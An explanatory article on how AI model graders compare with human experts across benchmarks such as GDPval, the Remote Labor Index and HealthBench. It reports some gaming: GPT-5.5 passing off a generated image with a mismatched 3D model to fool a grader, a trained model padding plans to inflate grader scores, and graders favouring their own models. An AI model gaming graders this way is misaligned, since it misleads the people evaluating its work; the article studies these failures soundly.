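The automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time for both models, yet it ranks the two models in the opposite order. Experts disagree with one another nearly as often as the grader disagrees with them, but if their disagreements come from individual taste, a larger panel will average them out. Rerunning the same automated grader doesn't remove a consistent bias.

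There is some evidence in GDPval that models favour their own answers when they act as graders. The automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, matched the experts less well on OpenAI's more capable models than on other developers' models. The team connects this with earlier findings of the same tendency.

Agreement was highest for weak models, regardless of who developed them, just as Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and humans agreed most on unevenly matched pairs. High average agreement across old and new models can therefore hide poor grading of the newest ones, which people usually want to compare.

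Other weaknesses are practical:

- The grader has no internet access, so it cannot assess tasks that depend on finding material online.
- It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks in other languages.
- It lacks some fonts, so a document may look different from what the expert saw.
- It transcribes speech imperfectly and struggles with other sounds, a problem for audio work.

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons and left them out of the agreement figures. The 66% agreement therefore applies only to tasks that suit the grader reasonably well. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

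### GDPval-AA replaces the experts

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version of the test. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, models work on the 220 public tasks in the same software, with web access and a command line. A grader model then compares their deliverables without knowing which model produced which, and the results are converted into Elo ratings.

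Elo ratings come from chess. Each competitor has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale,

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, gives ratings of 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5, 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,493.7 for GPT-5.5. Sol would beat GPT-5.5 in about 81% of comparisons. Fable 5 would beat Sol in about 52%, a lead so small that a slight preference in the grader could have produced it.

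The change lets Artificial Analysis test a new model without hiring professionals from 44 occupations, and every model gets the same tools. Ratings also have no upper limit, because a better model can always beat the previous best. Comparisons with professionals leave little room to tell models apart once the models match or beat the professionals 85% of the time.

The main drawback is that, without the comparison with a professional's work, a rating cannot show whether a model's work is good enough to use. The ratings also depend entirely on the model grader's judgement, which the original design used only as a cheap supplement to expert judgement.

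GDPval-AA ratings also can't be converted into win rates against human professionals. In April, GPT-5.5 had 84.9% wins or ties against professionals and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 67.3%. On an Elo scale, those results would put GPT-5.5 about 175 points ahead. On GDPval-AA, it was 531 points ahead of a preview version of the same Gemini model. The two evaluations also differed in their tools and treatment of ties, so the gap is not necessarily due to the model grader.

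OpenAI has moved away from the original measure in its announcements. It reported GDPval win rates in April 2026 and GDPval-AA ratings in July. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on work that clients had paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI built the index. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Epoch AI puts their total value at more than $140,000. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

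An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished project. Scale AI's research arm organises the human evaluators, who compare the result with the paid professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, presents the professional's work as a gold standard and does not describe hiding which version is the AI's, so the index may lack GDPval's protection against bias for or against AI.

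The best agent passed 2.5% of projects at the index's introduction in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave a figure of 41.3% for that model:

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
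| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some older reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, based on only 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the test before the model could attempt the remaining 22, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even if it had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model at the time.

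The increase comes partly from better setups. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first then revised its work. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The centre found that the critic improved results, but it did not publish scores for the older models with the new setup, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due to the models alone. Anthropic does not state on its page who judged the work for the November figures.

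It matters whether a human or a model judges the work, because the Center for AI Safety also tried an automated grader and got poor results. The grader, a model, opened the AI's and the human's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The centre adjusted the grader's strictness until it matched the human judges' pass rate of 3.3% on four older models, then applied it to two new ones. The grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively.

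A bathroom renovation task shows how an agent can fool an AI grader. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. A designer would make the pictures from a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that could not have produced it. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The centre argues that AI graders are weak at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are.

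The automated grader still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results (rank correlation 0.90), so it is useful for tracking which models are ahead. But matching human scores on older models did not guarantee that it would match them on newer ones, whose mistakes were harder to see.

### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but passed only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains more of this gap than project length does. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index call for 3D models, animation or sound. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly with the time a human needed. Some jobs that are quick for a skilled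 person, such as transcribing music, were still beyond the models tested in mid-2026.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. GDPval's prompts include nearly everything the worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. Their organisation, Epoch AI, later tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

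## Experts write the criteria and a model applies them

When experts write a rubric and a model grader applies it, the experts do most of their work only once, whereas GDPval's experts have to repeat their grading for every new model. Grading with expert-written rubrics has become the leading way to evaluate language models in medicine, and the best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

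Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health in 49 languages, each ending with a message the model must answer. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it and that its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and carries between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

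The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is then

score = points of all criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth +7, +5 and −6. An answer meets the first, misses the second, and makes the mistake described in the third. It scores (7 − 6) / (7 + 5) = 1/12, or about 8%. Without the mistake, it would score 7/12, or about 58%. The denominator includes only the positive points, so an answer with all the desired content and none of the listed mistakes scores 100%. If the penalties exceed the points earned, the score is zero.

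Because the points are added up, good content can make up for harmful content. An answer that meets both positive criteria but makes the mistake gets 6/12, or 50%. One that meets only the +5 criterion and makes no mistake gets 42%, although it might be safer for a patient. FrontierCode avoids this by giving zero for any missed essential condition.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and were written for it by a physician. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at 86%. The rest come from a list of 34 shared criteria that physicians wrote in advance. A shared criterion went into a conversation's rubric if at least two thirds of the physicians consulted thought it relevant.

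Once the rubrics exist, people without medical training can use them. Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical expertise, sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. GPT-4.1 then graded the Overviews against 41,180 criteria. They earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, so omissions were the bigger problem. Where a rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews made it. Having physicians grade the Overviews would have been far slower and more expensive.

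### Checking the grader against physicians

The score depends on GPT-4.1 applying the criteria as a physician would. To check this, OpenAI collected physicians' own verdicts on whether answers met the 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two per case. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a program that always chose "met" would reach about 0.44.

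Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707 against physicians, and physicians had 0.681 against one another. On these criteria, the model agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. However, physicians disagree with each other in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians' verdicts cover only the shared criteria, which make up 14% of the criteria in use. GPT-4.1 probably does better on the other 86%, the specific criteria, because these tend to name a concrete fact. When Farrow and colleagues had several models grade the same answers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on the specific criteria and only 0.31 on the shared ones. This is indirect evidence, since two models can agree and both be wrong.

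Other medical benchmarks, including *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), use the same kind of check. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds a rule for when a grader is good enough. Three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics marked 159 answers, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is rather lenient, because a team could widen the interval, and so make its grader more likely to pass, by checking fewer answers.

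### HealthBench Professional and the physicians' score

The original HealthBench consists mostly of patients' questions. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks that physicians wrote about their own work. The tasks cover consultations on diagnosis and treatment, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. About a third of the tasks come from red teaming, in which doctors try to expose a model's weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. GPT-5.4 grades the answers. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, since a longer answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more.

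Physicians also wrote answers to the tasks, with unlimited time and internet access, and these went through the same grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results:

| Source of the answers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
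| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI launched the benchmark together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search medical literature. The company selected the tasks and supplied the grader, and its own product came first. Selecting hard tasks probably doesn't explain the physicians' low score, because tasks that expose a model's weaknesses should, if anything, favour humans. The choice of grader is a bigger concern, given the signs in GDPval that models favour their own answers. A grader is less able to do this when it answers yes or no to a physician's criterion than when it picks the better of two documents. However, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points, and another grader might reverse their order.

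The 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the clinicians' version is harder to interpret. It could come from the search function and other clinical features, or from the product and the benchmark being built around the same idea of a good answer. The Decoder says it is unclear how much each contributes. OpenAI points to outside evaluations in which its models also rank at the top, such as Stanford's MedHELM. It has also published the tasks and rubrics, so others can repeat the grading with a different model.

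Physicians can score lower than a model on criteria written by physicians because writing a rubric is a different job from answering a question. A rubric writer thinks about everything an ideal answer should include, while a doctor answering a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows and lose points for it. Physicians also disagree about what matters, so one physician's good answer can miss another's criteria. The physicians' score of 43.7 means that they earned less than half of the available points, not that they would have treated more than half of the patients wrongly.

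Results from the original HealthBench fit this explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote answers on their own in September 2024 scored lowest, but they could improve answers from the models of the time by editing them, so they evidently knew things the models had missed. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians without help. Separate scores for accuracy and completeness, like those Agnoli and colleagues calculated for Google, would show whether the physicians on HealthBench Professional made more mistakes than the models or just wrote less.

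### ShotJudge gives the grader a marked example

Even a carefully worded criterion can leave room for interpretation. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to explain the main risks of an investment, the grader must decide whether one sentence about interest rates is enough. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* addresses this with ShotJudge, which shows the grader how experts marked another answer to the same task.

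It begins with GPT-5's answer to the task. Experts who don't know where the answer came from go through the rubric, mark each criterion as met or not met, and write down their reasons. Senior experts then check the marking. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric, GPT-5's answer and the experts' verdicts with their reasons, and marks a new model's answer in the same way. For criteria with weights w<sub>i</sub>, the score is

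S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. With weights of 10, 6 and 4, an answer that misses only the second criterion gets 14/20, or 70%. Unlike HealthBench, the formula has no negative points, so a false statement lowers the score only if it causes the answer to miss a criterion.

ByteDance reports that ShotJudge agreed with experts more often than it disagreed, by 52.0 percentage points. If every case counts as one or the other, it agreed in 76% of cases and disagreed in 24%. The team also found that grading with a marked example worked clearly better than grading without one.

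Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded the answers, also took the test and scored 38.2%, the lowest of the 14 models listed. The highest score was 66.2%. A grader with a detailed rubric doesn't need to be able to do the task, but its weakness could be a problem if a strong model solves a task in a way that neither the rubric nor the example covers.

ShotJudge also saves less than rubrics do, because experts have to mark an answer to every task before the grader can start. ByteDance did this for 245 of its 1,346 tasks.

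### Planting errors in answers

None of these checks shows whether the criteria cover the mistakes that matter. Farrow and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into answers and seeing whether the scores fell.

They used 500 questions from HealthBench, nearly all of HealthBench Professional, and about 520 questions from LiveMedBench, which takes its cases from online medical consultations. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. The researchers compiled 13 types of mistake that earlier studies had found in medical answers from language models, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. For each answer, the experiment then ran as follows:

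1. Two models decided which types of mistake could apply. A dosage error, for example, is possible only if the answer mentions a drug.
2. Another model rewrote the answer to include one mistake and left the rest as it was. It worked without reference to the rubric.
3. A program checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the mistake was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally.
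4. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately.

In one case, a parent asked about a child's ear infection. The original answer suggested a painkiller like acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and the altered one suggested aspirin, which can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked whether the mistakes mattered in 117 pairs of answers from HealthBench, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the mistake could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

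In most pairs, the mistake made no difference to the score:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Some of the score differences are noise. When GPT-4.1 regraded all the HealthBench pairs, the outcome changed for 13% of them. If every case in which the altered answer scored higher were noise, and noise favoured the original equally often, the rubrics would have detected the mistake in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs. The general result held with two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, which scored the original higher in only about 40% of pairs.

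The results on HealthBench varied greatly with the type of mistake. The second column below gives the share of reviews in which a clinician thought that the mistake could change diagnosis or treatment, from 18 reviews per type:

| Planted mistake | Could change care | Original scored higher | Same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to wait when the case is urgent | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% |
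| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% |

The clinicians unanimously considered wrong doses and thresholds important, yet the rubrics rarely detected them.

### Why the rubrics missed them

A rubric for a question about a child's fever might award points for recommending fluids, describing the symptoms that call for a doctor, and advising against leftover antibiotics. An answer that does all three but recommends ten times the correct dose of paracetamol would still score 100%, because no criterion covers the dose.

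To measure how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues had three models judge whether each conversation-specific criterion concerned the content that a planted mistake had changed. By majority vote, only 8.1% did. Coverage was best for urgent cases, where a question had 1.74 relevant criteria on average. A physician who reads about chest pain will write a criterion that the answer should mention emergency care, but cannot list every wrong drug dose a model might give or every study it might invent.

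A broad criterion such as "contains no factual errors" covers all of these in principle. But the grader then has to know the correct dose itself. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false answers to medical questions, Farrow and colleagues compared 12 general criteria of this kind with detailed rubrics that named the relevant facts. They measured

discrimination = share of pairs in which the true answer scores higher + half the share of ties

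so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With the general criteria, GPT-4.1 reached 0.79 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B only 0.58. With the detailed rubrics, they reached 0.83 and 0.79. Naming the facts made up for most of what the weaker grader did not know. The detailed rubrics had an unusual advantage, though, because the model that generated them had access to the text from which the true answers came.

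Making a rubric longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. HealthBench questions with 16 or more criteria produced fewer ties than those with six or fewer. But when the scores differed, the original answer scored higher only 68% of the time, compared with 88% for the short rubrics. Most of the additional criteria had nothing to do with the mistake, so they mainly added random variation to the grading. Rubrics can also be too short. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per task, compared with 11 on HealthBench, which probably explains much of its 89% tie rate. A high score there shows that an answer contains a couple of important things but gives little information about the rest of it.

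One limit of the experiment is that the mistakes were artificial, and physicians may more often anticipate the mistakes that models make on their own. Another is that nobody verified that o3's original answers were free of errors. Farrow and colleagues also mention an earlier test in which HealthBench scores changed sharply when sentences in an answer were turned into their opposites, but far less when irrelevant material was added. Rubrics can therefore detect errors in the content they cover, but they miss errors in the rest of the answer.

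That blind spot may grow as models improve. Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench experiment with OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak model that scored 18.5%, and the original answer scored higher than the altered one in 46.7% of pairs. For o3, which scored 60.7%, this happened in 30.8% of pairs. Longer answers account for around 40% of the difference between the two models, and the rest is unexplained. Good error detection is at least as important for newer models, and OpenAI still measures its progress with both benchmarks, as *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes.

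Developers also train models on rubric scores, so flaws in a rubric can affect the answers a model learns to give. If a rubric awards points for expected content but deducts none for unexpected falsehoods, training on its scores does not discourage those falsehoods. Farrow and colleagues cite a study in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less accurate.

### Possible remedies

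One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of mistake. When Farrow and colleagues did this on part of HealthBench, the grader detected 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the unnecessary referrals to urgent care and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. These figures overstate the grader's ability, because the rubric named exactly the types of mistake the researchers had planted. The grader also frequently flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

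Another approach is to check the facts separately. A program splits the answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and has a model decide whether the results support it. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The fact-checker flagged about 78% of the planted mistakes and did especially well on wrong doses and invented evidence, which are hard to cover in a rubric.

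It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been errors by o3, and others may have been true statements that the search failed to confirm, but telling them apart requires a clinician's review. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching a collection of reliable medical texts instead of the open web, which should reduce the false alarms, and they recommend keeping clinicians involved where mistakes could harm patients. A fact-checker could make that more practical, since reading only the flagged claims takes a doctor much less time than grading whole answers.

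## How closely model graders agree with experts

HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but that result may not hold in other fields. In studies where experts and model graders marked the same work, agreement ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance. Most of that variation comes from what the graders had to judge, and some from how each study measured agreement.

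### Four comparisons outside medicine

Model graders matched expert judgement most closely in *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a computer security study. The team gave AI agents a copy of a hacked server's disk and asked for a report on the break-in and a plan to repair the damage. The team had staged the attacks itself, so it knew what a complete report should contain, and it divided this into 280 checkpoints. An agent can earn up to three points on each checkpoint for finding and explaining the problem, and up to two for the repair plan. Three models from different developers grade each checkpoint, and their average is the score. To test these graders, the team had a security expert grade ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The expert's scores and the models' average correlated at 0.96 and differed by 0.15 points on average.

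In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese legal questions. Legal experts wrote an average of 19 criteria per question, each covering one point that an answer either meets or misses. For example, in a case where three creditors claim the same car, one criterion requires the answer to rank the garage with the unpaid repair bill first. Three experts marked six models' answers to 50 questions. The grader, the fairly small model Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of the criteria.

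Research plans were much harder to grade. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to plan machine-learning studies. Twenty-five experts compared its plans with those of the original model. Three experts judged the two plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 matched it only 50.0% of the time.

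The fourth study, *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation* (Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues, 2025), scored five models' answers to 113 questions from prospective students at a Polish university. It used ROUGE, BERTScore and a model grader. ROUGE, like BLEU, counts the words an answer shares with a reference. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words by turning them into numbers that reflect their context. The model grader's scores came closest to the experts', but all the automated scores differed significantly from the experts' scores.

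| Study | Work graded | Experts and sample | Automated grader | Match with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Security reports | 1 expert, 60 checkpoints, 10 attempts each | Average of three models | Correlation 0.96, weighted kappa 0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | Legal answers, single criteria | 3 experts, 50 questions, 6 models | Qwen3.6-27B | Raw agreement 79%, kappa 0.59 |
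| Goel and colleagues | Research plans, choice of the better one | 3 experts for each of 100 goals | GPT-5, the best of three | Raw agreement 75%, kappa 0.44 |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans, single criteria | Same experts and goals | Three models separately | Raw agreement 39–59%, kappa 0.10–0.25 |
| Balsamski and colleagues | Admissions answers | 3 or 4 experts (the paper gives both), 113 questions, 5 models | ROUGE, BERTScore, a model grader | All differ significantly, model grader closest |

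Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scales that treats a near miss as partial agreement.

### Why the results differ

The measures in the last column capture different things. A grader that always gives one point less than the expert has a perfect correlation with the expert but a raw agreement of zero. The small average difference for the security reports rules out such a constant gap there. GDPval's 66% agreement, compared with 71% between experts, includes half credit for cases where only one side calls a tie.

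The admissions study tested whether automated and expert scores were at the same level, which gives little information about whether the same answers score well on both. Among the five systems that the experts rated, GPT-4o had the highest average score from all three automated methods but the fourth-highest from the experts. It replied "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions, and the experts gave it the lowest rating 64 times. The model grader assessed fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, and an "I don't know" answer can score quite well on some of these.

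Model graders and experts agree more easily when the criteria are specific and factual. One checkpoint in a security evaluation might be whether the report found the scheduled task that restarts the attacker's program. The task is on the disk, and the report either mentions it or doesn't. Graders have no comparable fact to check when they judge whether a research plan would be useful to a graduate student.

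The same pattern appears within Goel and colleagues' study. The three graders agreed with the experts 78–84% of the time on which plan better met the stated requirements, but only 50–66% on which was clearer to carry out. However, GPT-5's kappa was 0.33 on both questions. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77% of comparisons on requirements and 44% on clarity, so a grader that also leaned towards the trained model would match them more often on requirements without judging individual plans any better. The graders' agreement with each other is better evidence of the pattern, with a kappa of about 0.6 on whether a plan covered a criterion and below 0.35 on whether its reasoning was convincing or whether it overlooked a flaw.

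Agreement also depends on how far apart the answers are in quality. An attempt at a security checkpoint can miss the problem entirely or fix it completely. The research plans came from two versions of the same model, and the experts gave them average scores of 7.9 and 7.3 out of 10. All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, chance alone would produce a unanimous choice for

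0.7<sup>3</sup> + 0.3<sup>3</sup> = 37%

of the goals. This calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that the experts barely agreed on which goals the training had helped with. GPT-5 therefore had an unsteady standard to match, and its 75% has a margin of error of about nine points.

Finally, a grader and an expert can apply different standards to the same criterion. The graders agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time when the experts judged that a research plan missed a criterion, but only 22–49% of the time when they judged that it met one. The experts tended to count a criterion as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. The graders had instructions to check seven further guidelines, such as whether the plan gave specific details and a convincing rationale, and to count the criterion as unmet if the plan violated any of them. GPT-5 was the best grader at choosing between plans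 but agreed least with the experts on single criteria.

This kind of disagreement is the easiest to fix. Evaluators can use a small random sample of expert grades to correct the average score for a grader's strictness, and marked examples, as in ShotJudge, can show the grader how to score partial success.

### Correct rankings from unreliable verdicts

On the legal questions, the grader differed from an expert on about one verdict in five, yet it put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the expert did. Both figures can be true because random errors largely cancel when a model's score combines many verdicts. Suppose a grader gets a share e of its verdicts wrong at random. A model that really meets a share p of the criteria will then appear to meet

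observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If the grader is wrong 20% of the time, a model that meets 70% of the criteria appears to meet 62%, and one that meets 60% appears to meet 56%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the better model still ranks first. With 50 questions and about 19 criteria each, every model receives about 950 verdicts, so chance would rarely reverse a six-point gap.

Chance could easily reverse a gap of one point. The two leading models on the full legal benchmark, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, are 0.09 points apart, and Chen and colleagues treat them as tied. The team also replaced the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 in turn. Each replacement put at least 151 of the 153 pairs among 18 models in the same order as the original grader. This agreement is higher than the 90% match with experts, but the test was easier. Four of the 18 models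 scored below 18% and the other 14 above 56%, so 56 of the pairs would be hard for any grader to get wrong. The experts had marked only models from the upper group, so their comparison included none of these easy pairs.

Errors also cancel only if they do not favour one model. When they do, the result can depend on the choice of grader, as it did for the research plans. In automated comparisons on machine-learning goals, the trained model won 62% of the time according to GPT-5, 80% according to Gemini and 52% according to Claude Sonnet 4. Experts preferred it 70% of the time, so all three graders agreed with them on which model was better. On medical goals, GPT-5 and Gemini again preferred the trained model, but Claude preferred the original in about 70% of comparisons. Goel and colleagues had no expert comparisons for medicine, so nobody knows which preference was right.

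### Position, length and a grader's own style

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a grader compares two equally good models and cannot distinguish their answers by quality in 30% of comparisons. If it picks the first answer in all of those and splits the other 70% evenly between the models, the model always shown first wins 35% + 30% = 65% of the comparisons.

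The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. This doubles the number of judgements, but the share of changed verdicts also gives an estimate of position bias for that grader and task. Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, because many graders are inconsistent between runs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade some of the same news summaries three times on a five-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in about 25% of the comparisons between runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 2%. Evaluators who swap the order should therefore also repeat some comparisons in the same order, and attribute to position only the changes beyond the rate found in those repeats.

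When a grader chooses from a list of options, such as levels on a scale, evaluators can shuffle the list. Shuffling spreads position bias evenly over the options, so the bias does not favor any option on average, but it can still affect individual verdicts.

Graders' preference for longer answers is harder to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. When Goel and colleagues trained their model on a grader's scores, its plans quickly grew longer. They penalised final plans over 750 words but let the model reason at any length beforehand. HealthBench Professional instead adjusts the score for length after grading.

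A model can pad its writing even under a word limit. As training went on, the plans included more superfluous detail, and the grader used for training, a Qwen model, kept raising its scores. After about 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4's scores no longer tracked them. Claude had helped select the research goals and criteria for the training, but its grades did not serve as training scores. The team used the version from step 100. A second grader that does not supply the training scores can therefore show when a model is learning to raise only the first grader's scores.

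Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text from its own model or a related one. GDPval reported signs of it, but Wang and colleagues found little in the grading of their security reports. For each model family, they compared each grader's scores with the average of all three graders. GPT-5.4 Pro was the strictest, but no grader was noticeably more generous to its own family.

This check is somewhat weaker than it looks. The average includes the grader under test, so if one grader alone gave its relatives an extra 0.3 points, it would exceed the average by only 0.2. The check would also miss a preference that all three graders share. The narrow checkpoints, like HealthBench's criteria, leave less room for self-preference than a choice between two documents would.

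Averaging scores from several developers' graders protects against bias better than removing model names does, because the graders' biases toward their own developers' models partly cancel out.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Averaging several graders' scores removes the errors they don't share but keeps the ones they do. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this overlap in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 verdicts on single criteria from nine sets of human-graded texts, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. The graders were three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two classifiers. A classifier returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation, so one might expect its errors to differ from a language model's.

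Seven of the nine sets used graded scales, and on all seven the model graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For ratings of assistants' replies, the weighted kappa was 0.66 between graders and 0.31 between graders and the human labels.

The researchers then took the 12 errors about which one classifier, Jev, was most confident in each of those seven sets. Three language models judged these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. Because some wrong answers are common, the researchers also checked how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. Based on those rates, about 50% of the verdicts would have matched if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors.

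The automated graders shared one such error on the essays. Human raters put 36% of their marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put no more than about 4% there. A vote among these four graders would be just as harsh as each of them alone. Across all the sets, a panel's middle verdict never clearly beat the best single grader. In the study of research plans, a majority vote of three models matched the experts 69% of the time, less often than GPT-5 alone, although the margins of error overlap.

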